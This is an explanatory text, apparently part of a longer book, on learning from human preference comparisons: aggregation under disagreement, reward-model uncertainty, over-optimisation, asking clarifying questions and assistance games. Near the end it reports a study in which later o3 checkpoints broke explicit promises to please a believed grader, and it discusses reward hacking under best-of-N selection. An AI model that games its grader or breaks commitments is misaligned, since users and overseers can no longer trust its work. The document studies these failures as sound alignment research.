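An option's *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, every option's expected wins equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it has more expected wins and therefore more actual wins. When every option appears in the same number of comparisons, ranking by wins is the same as ranking by Borda count.

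Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses accordingly:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. B leads because every rater prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A.

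If we can add up different people's values, B may also be much worse than A on average. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values B, C and A at 1, 0.5 and 0. A's average value is 6, and B's is 1. But if the larger group's values were 1, 0.9 and 0, A's average would be 0.6 and B's 0.94. The raters would make the same choices in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices can pick the better answer in both.

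The fitted ranking matches the average values if the hidden influences on each option are independent and follow the same distribution (with mild conditions on its shape). Random moods might satisfy this, but family income in the college example does not, because it affects answers about grants far more than answers about essays.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

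As with the Lisbon answers, the ranking also depends on which pairs the developers show. If raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A gets the highest score. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using rewards they estimated for each political group. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them.

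### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts that a rater prefers a to b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1, a wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

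The team tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half of the comparisons reflect which answer was more helpful and half reflect which was less harmful. The reward model wasn't given the criterion the rater had used. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

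| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

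The cautious versions judge each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. Without this change, both new models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one, so it accounts for the whole improvement. The team tested only the reward models' scores, not chatbots trained on them. Judging by the bottom 1% also gives a small group of objectors nearly a veto, which is better suited to screening out harmful answers than to settling matters of taste.

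The method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The means explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the two combined. But random errors can also produce a wide range of scores, and the developer needs to know whether the range comes from errors or from lasting disagreement.

### What anonymous comparisons hide

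Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. They may all be choosing at random, or half may always prefer one answer and half the other. Or they may all think neither answer is better, and pick one only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. A developer would want to average out random errors, personalise for lasting differences, and ask for more information when raters have no preference.

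Asking a rater the same question twice separates random errors from lasting differences between raters. If all disagreement is random, a rater contradicts herself as often as she contradicts other people, and if it all comes from lasting differences, she never contradicts herself. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and they assume that a rater judges the question afresh each time. If she remembers and repeats her first answer, her preference will look firmer than it is.

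A harder task is to recover the whole mix, meaning what types of rater there are and how common each one is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show why one comparison per rater isn't enough in general. Suppose half of all travellers are price-minded and half are time-minded, and a third flight, midway between the cheap and the fast one, is worth 1 to everyone. At β = 1, these travellers produce the same results on every pair as travellers who don't care which flight they take:

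| Choice | Half price-minded, half time-minded | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap or fast | 50% cheap | 50% cheap |
| Cheap or midway | 50% cheap | 50% cheap |
| Midway or fast | 50% midway | 50% midway |
| All three on offer | 38% cheap, 24% midway, 38% fast | 33% each |

In every pair of flights, the preferences of price-minded and time-minded travellers exactly cancel. A choice from three flights provides evidence about two of the same person's preferences at once. Someone who picks the flight midway between the other two has ranked it above both, and people with strong tastes seldom do this.

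Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that data from unlimited raters, who each choose one of three options, are enough to identify the whole mix of tastes. Rankings of three options also work because they include such a choice. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that these features vary enough, that extreme weights are rare enough, and that raters' tastes are unrelated to the options they see.

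Pairs are sometimes enough if we assume there are few types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that with exactly two Bradley–Terry types and at least five options, the pairwise percentages identify both types and their shares in all but exceptional cases. Five options give ten percentages for nine unknowns: four relative scores for each type, and the share of one type. Four options would give only six percentages for seven unknowns. One exception is two types with exactly opposite tastes and equal shares, as in the table. The result also assumes that we know the percentages exactly, and mixes close to an exception would presumably take very many comparisons to identify.

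Another solution is to record which comparisons came from the same rater. Enough varied comparisons from one person identify the weight that person gives each feature, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, which can be in the thousands for a language model.

### Raters who differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, avoid the problem of identifying types by assuming that all raters share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. A rater with characteristics x prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability

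σ(k(x) × [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])

where k(x) is a rationality parameter that depends on things like her age and her experience with language models. Their program estimates r and k together, by repeatedly improving one while it holds the other fixed. They prove that, from a good enough starting point and under certain conditions, the estimates approach the true values. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards that allow for the uncertainty about k.

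They applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 raters from 75 countries. Raters who were somewhat familiar with language models had an estimated reliability 0.20 higher than the baseline group (95% interval 0.196 to 0.210). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the comparisons as independent even though each rater contributed about 28 on average.

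The intervals for individual answers are much wider. Two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so Liu, Lu and Sun count the comparison as a tie. They also picked the best of 20 to 128 candidate answers by the lower end of each interval instead of by the estimate, and the chosen answers scored about 1–2% higher on a separate reward model.

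These intervals measure only how precisely the data determine the reward function, assuming the model is right. In another example, a user asked for a Bloody Mary recipe. One answer gave a tequila version, and the other listed the usual vodka ingredients but then continued with unrelated messages. The tequila recipe won, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71, but a user who wanted vodka might still prefer the other answer.

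Assuming a shared reward function can also make a difference in taste look like a defect. If the model uses a price-minded traveller's reward function for everyone, it can reproduce a time-minded traveller's choices perfectly by giving her a reliability of −1. It then represents her as a price-minded person who usually acts against her own interests.

### How much average value can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how badly a method can serve people on average when they have different reward functions. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the possible value. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry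 model based on her own values, with the same β for everyone.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost 50–50. A is worth 0.20 on average and the other answers 0.08, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer is A. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it has only about four times the effect on the choice probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

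Gölz and colleagues prove these bounds for unlimited data:

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The middle column assumes many possible answers and one comparison per person. The bounds grow with β because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

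If the policy must also stay close to a reference policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer C that the reference policy almost never gives, so the trained model can in practice choose only between A and B. Most people like A a little, while a tiny minority loves B. B can then get a higher score than A by beating C slightly more often, although A is worth far more on average. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be this large when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

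They point out that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena also fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with very different needs. The top-ranked chatbot may therefore not be the most useful on average.

### Nash learning and cyclic preferences

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The Borda counts of A, B and C are 52.5%, 55% and 42.5%, so RLHF without a penalty would always give answer B, even though most raters prefer A to B.

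Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce a cycle of preferences, or even every set of preferences that has a consistent order. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the misfit on each set of three answers with a quantity based on the log odds. The model can fit the preferences if and only if this quantity is zero for every set of three.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and others proposed in 2024, doesn't need scores. It looks for a policy whose answers raters prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any other policy. In game theory, this is an equilibrium between two players who each try to give the answer that raters prefer. In the example, the policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against a policy that always gives A, its A answers tie, which counts as half a win, its B answers win 35% of the time, and its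 C answers win 60% of the time. Its average win rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50%, and it's also 50% against a policy that always gives B or always gives C.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning, even when the policy must stay close to a reference policy. This guarantee holds whichever pairs the developers show, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. It relies on people choosing less consistently when their preferences are weaker. If people always follow their rankings, as in the 60–40 example, Nash learning gives the majority's answer A, even when the majority barely prefers it and the minority would lose a lot.

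### Separate models for different people

The other approach is to train several policies instead of one for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a version of DPO that sorts raters into types while it trains a policy for each type. It estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, trains each type's policy on the raters' data weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The designer has to choose the number of types.

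The team tested this on simulated users who each made a single choice. Each user had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. For those two, the best of the trained models predicted 58% of choices correctly when users had picked from three options, compared with 52% and 55% when they had picked from two. Models that knew each user's personality reached 76% and 77%. Three options helped, but one choice per user was still very little to learn from.

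If the assistant won't know its user's type, the developer has to combine the models into one policy. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest regret among the user types. In a simulation based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

Shirali and colleagues instead average the types' reward functions. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of the types' rewards ranks the answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off type fails this test, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's rewards. Adding 100 to one type's rewards changes none of its choices, but it can change which type counts as worst off. Regret avoids this problem because it is the difference between the best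 achievable reward and the policy's reward, so the added constant cancels.

Comparing averages or regrets between groups still requires a common scale. Behaviour reveals only the product of β and the rewards, so if a developer assumes the same β for everyone, a group that chooses more consistently will count as having stronger preferences.

### Where fairness comes in

More data would not settle every disagreement between these methods. Suppose a company has to book one flight for all its staff, and knows that 70% are price-minded and 30% are time-minded. A compromise flight is worth 1.2 to everyone:

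| | Value to price-minded staff | Value to time-minded staff | Average value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Fast flight | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Compromise | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The company would book the cheap flight if it wanted to maximise the average or follow the majority, and the compromise if it wanted to minimise the largest regret. It has nothing left to estimate, so to choose between these rules it has to decide what it owes the minority.

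Weighting everyone equally is also a choice. If the time-minded staff are mostly parents who need to get home, the company might count their interests double. The cheap flight's weighted average then falls to 1.08, and the compromise scores highest by that rule too. Shirali and colleagues use the plain average, but call how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question. They accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and they warn against treating the trained policy as a statement of what the population wants.

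Booking separate flights would give everyone a value of 2. Personalisation can avoid the conflict this way when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. But Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Someone has to decide which questions need a shared standard, and comparisons between answers don't settle that.

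## How should a system act when it is unsure what people want?

The travel assistant eventually has to book a flight, even if it is still unsure what its user wants. The usual rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if the goal is the only unknown, the assistant can do this by optimising the *posterior mean*, the average of the possible reward functions.

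The shortcut works because a policy leads to the same average fare and travel time whatever the user wants. If Φ(π) lists these averages for policy π, and w lists the weights she puts on them, the policy is worth w·Φ(π) to her, and

average of w·Φ(π) over the posterior = (average of w)·Φ(π)

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) use the same fact to evaluate policies quickly. They measure Φ(π) once, then multiply to get the policy's value under each of 200,000 sampled reward functions.

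The shortcut requires a common scale for the possible goals, which behaviour doesn't determine. Brown and colleagues set the scale by scaling every vector of weights to the same length, but another convention could produce a different average.

### Extra caution as insurance

Under this rule, the spread of the posterior doesn't matter once we know its mean. Suppose a flight on a small propeller plane is worth 4 to most users but −16 to the few who are terrified of such planes, while a flight on a larger plane is worth 1.5 to everyone. If the assistant puts the chance that the user is terrified at 10%, the small plane is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 on average, so the assistant should book it. The average already includes the possible loss of 16, so the assistant would be counting that loss twice if it were any more cautious.

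But if the correct probability is 15%, the small plane is worth only 1. A cautious assistant that books the larger plane anyway loses 0.5 per booking if the probability is 10% and gains 0.5 if it is 15%. Being more cautious than the posterior mean justifies therefore protects against a wrong posterior. This protection is often worthwhile, because a program with a wrong model of human behaviour can become confident of the wrong goal.

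### Why the best-looking answer disappoints

The reward models used to train language models usually give a best-fitting score instead of a posterior mean. As a result, the answer with the highest score is, on average, worse than its score indicates. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds an independent standard normal error to each. The highest score averages about 3.5, but the true quality of that answer averages only about 1.8.

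An answer can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and the winner is usually somewhat of both. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. For normal variables with mean zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the correction:

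expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Here both variances are 1, so we should halve every score. This doesn't change which answer ranks highest, but the correction can do so when some scores are less reliable than others. If answer A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, its expected quality is 1.5. If answer B scores 4 with an error variance of 3, its expected quality is only 1. An assistant that maximises expected reward should therefore choose A, even without extra caution.

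Under these assumptions, choosing from more answers still helps. With 10,000 candidates, the top score averages about 5.4 and its true quality about 2.7. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for instance if a few answers are badly overrated. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns a score of 10, although its true quality is −2:

| Answers generated | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner |
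|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −0.4 |

With 10 answers, the trick hardly ever appears, but with 1,000 it appears 63% of the time and is chosen whenever it does. Researchers use the term *over-optimisation* for when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls.

### How over-optimisation grows

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. For the optimisation, they used reinforcement learning and *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

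They described the results with two curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the true reward gained is approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the rationality parameter). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The team chose this curve using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally allowed more optimisation before quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

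Later work explains parts of this pattern. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and several related methods, as selection becomes stronger, average true quality keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to improve steadily. If quality rises and then falls, a developer who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can find the peak and stop there.

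*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how reward errors affect KL-penalised training. If a reward model overrates an answer by e, the best policy for that reward model gives the answer exp(e/τ) times the weight it would get under the true reward, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. An error of 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 at τ = 1 and by about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

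### Lower confidence bounds

One remedy is to reward an option for what it is probably worth at least, by subtracting a multiple of its uncertainty from its estimated value. Researchers call this *pessimism*. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, apply it to the gain over a starting policy π₀:

estimated gain − k × √(Σ [π(y) − π₀(y)]² × σ²(y))

where σ²(y) is the variance of the error in answer y's score and k sets the degree of caution. Moving probability towards an answer costs more when its score is less certain.

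To show that reward scores are uncertain, Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. In a simulation with three options, a policy that ignored uncertainty ended up worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that allowed for it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their form of caution never increases the risk of ending below the starting policy, if the errors are normal and independent and their sizes are known. They acknowledge that the less cautious policy may earn more reward when the estimates are good.

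Brown and colleagues found both the benefit and the cost in Atari games. They inferred a posterior over reward functions from 12 ranked demonstrations, then calculated each policy's average value and its 5th percentile, the value it would exceed under 95% of the sampled reward functions:

| Policy | Average value | 5th percentile | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
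| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing kept the game running for almost 100,000 steps, so even a small inferred reward for each step would add up to a high value. Checking the 5th percentile revealed this problem, but in Breakout the same check favoured doing nothing over an excellent player. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so a player who scored 401 was just as unfamiliar as one who never released the ball.

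Pessimism alone could not distinguish good unfamiliar behavior from bad, but adding two ranked games corrected the mistake. The researchers ranked one game by the excellent player above all the demonstrations and one idle game below them. The excellent player's 5th percentile then rose to 289, and the 5th percentile for doing nothing fell to −13.5.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Developers often estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several and comparing their scores. They can also average the scores to cancel some of the errors. In the example with 100 answers, averaging ten reward models with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 1.8 to 2.4. A perfect reward model would reach 2.5.

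Suppose instead that half of the error variance is common to all the models, because they learned from the same raters or started from the same language model. Ten models then reach only 2.01, and no number of models can exceed 2.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as an ensemble of n models grows, the result of training on its average score approaches the result of training on the component that the models' scores share. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the shared component is wrong, training therefore approaches the wrong result as models are added.

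Lower confidence bounds also fail when the models share an error. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the error produces no disagreement between them, so the measured uncertainty is too low.

### Bayesian reward models

A single model can represent uncertainty too. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write an answer's reward as

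r = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ

where a₁ to aₖ measure how strongly the answer shows each of k learned factors, and g₁ to gₖ are the factors' weights for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative, and each has a prior that encourages most of them to be close to zero. The model learns an approximate posterior over them, using the Bradley–Terry model as the likelihood.

The Bayesian model's prior makes it harder for the model to rely on many weak clues, such as length. In a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12 for the Bayesian model and 0.49 for a standard reward model. On ordinary comparisons, the Bayesian model chose the preferred answer 74.2% of the time after training on 40,000 examples. A standard model did so 68.8% of the time with the same data and 72.1% with ten times as much.

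The team also used a Bayesian reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and on average preferred the trained version's answer in 51% of them and the original model's in 31%. Because the trained version was compared only with the original model, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian method rather than the extra training.

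### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use unfamiliarity as a substitute for uncertainty. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity when it reads typical answers. The prediction tends to be worse for unusual answers, so they choose the answer with the highest

score − λ × squared prediction error

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. With 512 candidate answers per problem, the selected answer was correct this often:

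| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented the decline and also beat the 79.3% peak that selection by score alone had reached with fewer candidates. A penalty can discourage the selection of overrated answers but can't make a bad score informative, and on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best.

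Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place and put a short, correctly formatted answer first. The penalty would not catch a familiar mistake, however, and it might push down a brilliant but unusual solution.

### A written objective as evidence

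These remedies start from a reward model learned from data. When a designer writes the objective by hand, the system can use *inverse reward design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proposal to treat the written formula as evidence about what she wants. The likelihood assumes that a designer tends to write formulas that produce good behaviour in the situations she has in mind:

P(written formula | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the formula produces in those situations)

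Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true goal.

Suppose the designer of a travel assistant writes a formula that scores flights only by fare. She may care only about fares, or she may also dislike overnight stopovers but have forgotten to mention them. A cheap overnight flight saves money worth 3 to her, and the stopover has a value of 0 if she cares only about fares or −8 if she dislikes stopovers. The two goals start out equally likely, and she could have written the formula with or without a penalty for stopovers.

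If none of her test routes had an overnight flight, both formulas would have produced the same bookings, so the missing penalty is no evidence about what she wants, and the goals remain equally likely. When an overnight flight appears later, its expected value relative to an ordinary flight is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 8) = −1, so the assistant should avoid it.

If her test routes did include such a flight, a designer who disliked stopovers would have seen the assistant book it and would probably have added the penalty. At β = 1, she would have left the penalty out only 0.7% of the time, compared with 95% for a designer who cared only about fares. The same formula now makes it over 99% likely that the designer doesn't mind stopovers, so the assistant should book the flight. This assumes that someone included stopovers in the list of possible concerns. If they are missing, the assistant will read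 the formula literally.

### What a question is worth

The assistant could also ask the user which flight she prefers. Suppose it is 70% sure that she cares most about price, and the right flight is worth 2 to her and the wrong one 0. Without asking, it should book the cheap flight, which is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average. If it asks and her answer is reliable, it can always book the right flight, which is worth 2. Asking therefore adds 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, so the assistant should ask if the inconvenience to her, measured on the same scale, is less than 0.6.

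If she is price-minded with probability p, the answer is worth twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 98%, that is only 0.04, so even slight annoyance at being asked outweighs it. A good compromise also makes asking less valuable. If a flight worth 1.5 to either kind of user is available, the answer is worth 0.5 at p = 70%, rather than 0.6.

An answer has value only if it can change the decision. Suppose the user answers carelessly and is right only 70% of the time. If she says she is time-minded, the probability that she is price-minded falls from 70% to 50%, and the cheap flight is still as good as the fast one. The assistant has learned something about her, but the answer has no value for this booking. If she is right 80% of the time, the answer is worth 0.2. Choosing questions by expected information gain, as the news-reading system OPEN does, doesn't take into account whether the answer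 could change the decision.

If the assistant updates correctly and can still take the same actions, the answer itself can't reduce its expected reward, because it could always act as it would have without the answer. But questions take time and attention, and sometimes it is better to let the user correct a mistake. Suppose answering a question and correcting a booking each reduce the reward by 0.1, and corrections cause no other loss. Asking first gives an expected reward of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. Booking the cheap flight and letting her change it if necessary gives 2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.97. With a non-refundable ticket, booking immediately gives only 1.4, so the assistant should ask. A similar calculation can give a system a reason to defer to a person who can switch it off.

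### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this calculation to language-model assistants. Their method, REVOIR, works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings serve as approximate posterior weights.
2. It simulates how a user with each intention would answer a question, updates the weights, and estimates how good the best response would then be.
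3. It asks the question if the expected reward, after subtracting the cost of asking and answering, is higher than that of acting immediately.

In one test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

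The second test used ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty were almost as accurate as REVOIR when the assistant's first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied more on corrections and asked fewer questions. Ordinary reasoning models seldom asked for clarification, and raising their reasoning effort generally made them ask less.

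Language models simulated the users in both tests, so the results don't show how real people would react to the questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. Its estimate of an answer's value depends on the language model's own ratings of what the user might mean. If the model doesn't propose the user's true intention, REVOIR may not ask a question.

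### When a model follows its grader

The system described so far tries to do what the person wants and lacks only information. Reinforcement learning may instead produce a model that tries to satisfy whatever process scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) tested for this. The study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training.

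The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
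|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests involving harmless choices of style, the model's tendency to follow the grader's wishes over those of users or leadership also rose during training, though not equally in every test. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

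The documents themselves may have influenced the results. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The findings also come from coding tasks and unfinished models, so they don't show how often the released o3 behaves this way.

Better reward estimates would remove one cause of the problem, because a grader that scores dishonest answers highly directly trains a model to be dishonest. But even if the grader were always right during training, a model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is a high score would take the same actions, such as booking the same flights, and receive the same rewards, so training would not favour the first. Making the grader more accurate even removes some of the cases in which the two would behave differently during training. They may still behave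 differently later, when nobody is grading or when the grader can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

Lower confidence bounds and ensembles are both limited because they change the score a model receives but not why the model pursues that score. Developers therefore need tests in which the user and the grader want different things. Capable models can recognise an obvious test, so Højmark and colleagues put the conflict into the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. In one of their examples, a model sided with the users because it expected the graders to reward that choice.

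## Does uncertainty about goals keep a system open to correction?

A travel assistant that is uncertain what its user wants can gain by asking her before it books. It may have a similar incentive to let her cancel a booking or switch off the assistant itself. If so, a machine that is uncertain about its objective would accept correction without a special rule requiring it to. Critics argue that this incentive disappears in the cases where people would most need to stop the machine.

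### Assistance games

Most of this debate uses a model from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The model, called an *assistance game*, has two players, a person and a machine. The person's reward function is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only she sees the result. In each round, both players see the current state and act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on her reward function. A machine that watches her make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring her coffee rather than acquire her taste for it.

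Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she may do better by teaching the machine what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a machine that has watched her then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A machine designed to expect this behaviour can infer only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

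In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Within this range, 92 items of the better kind are worth less than the mixed plan's total of 51.

The team also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards were. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot had less regret after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. A behavioural model that assumes people give expert demonstrations may therefore be wrong for the users who best understand the machine.

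### Planning and learning together

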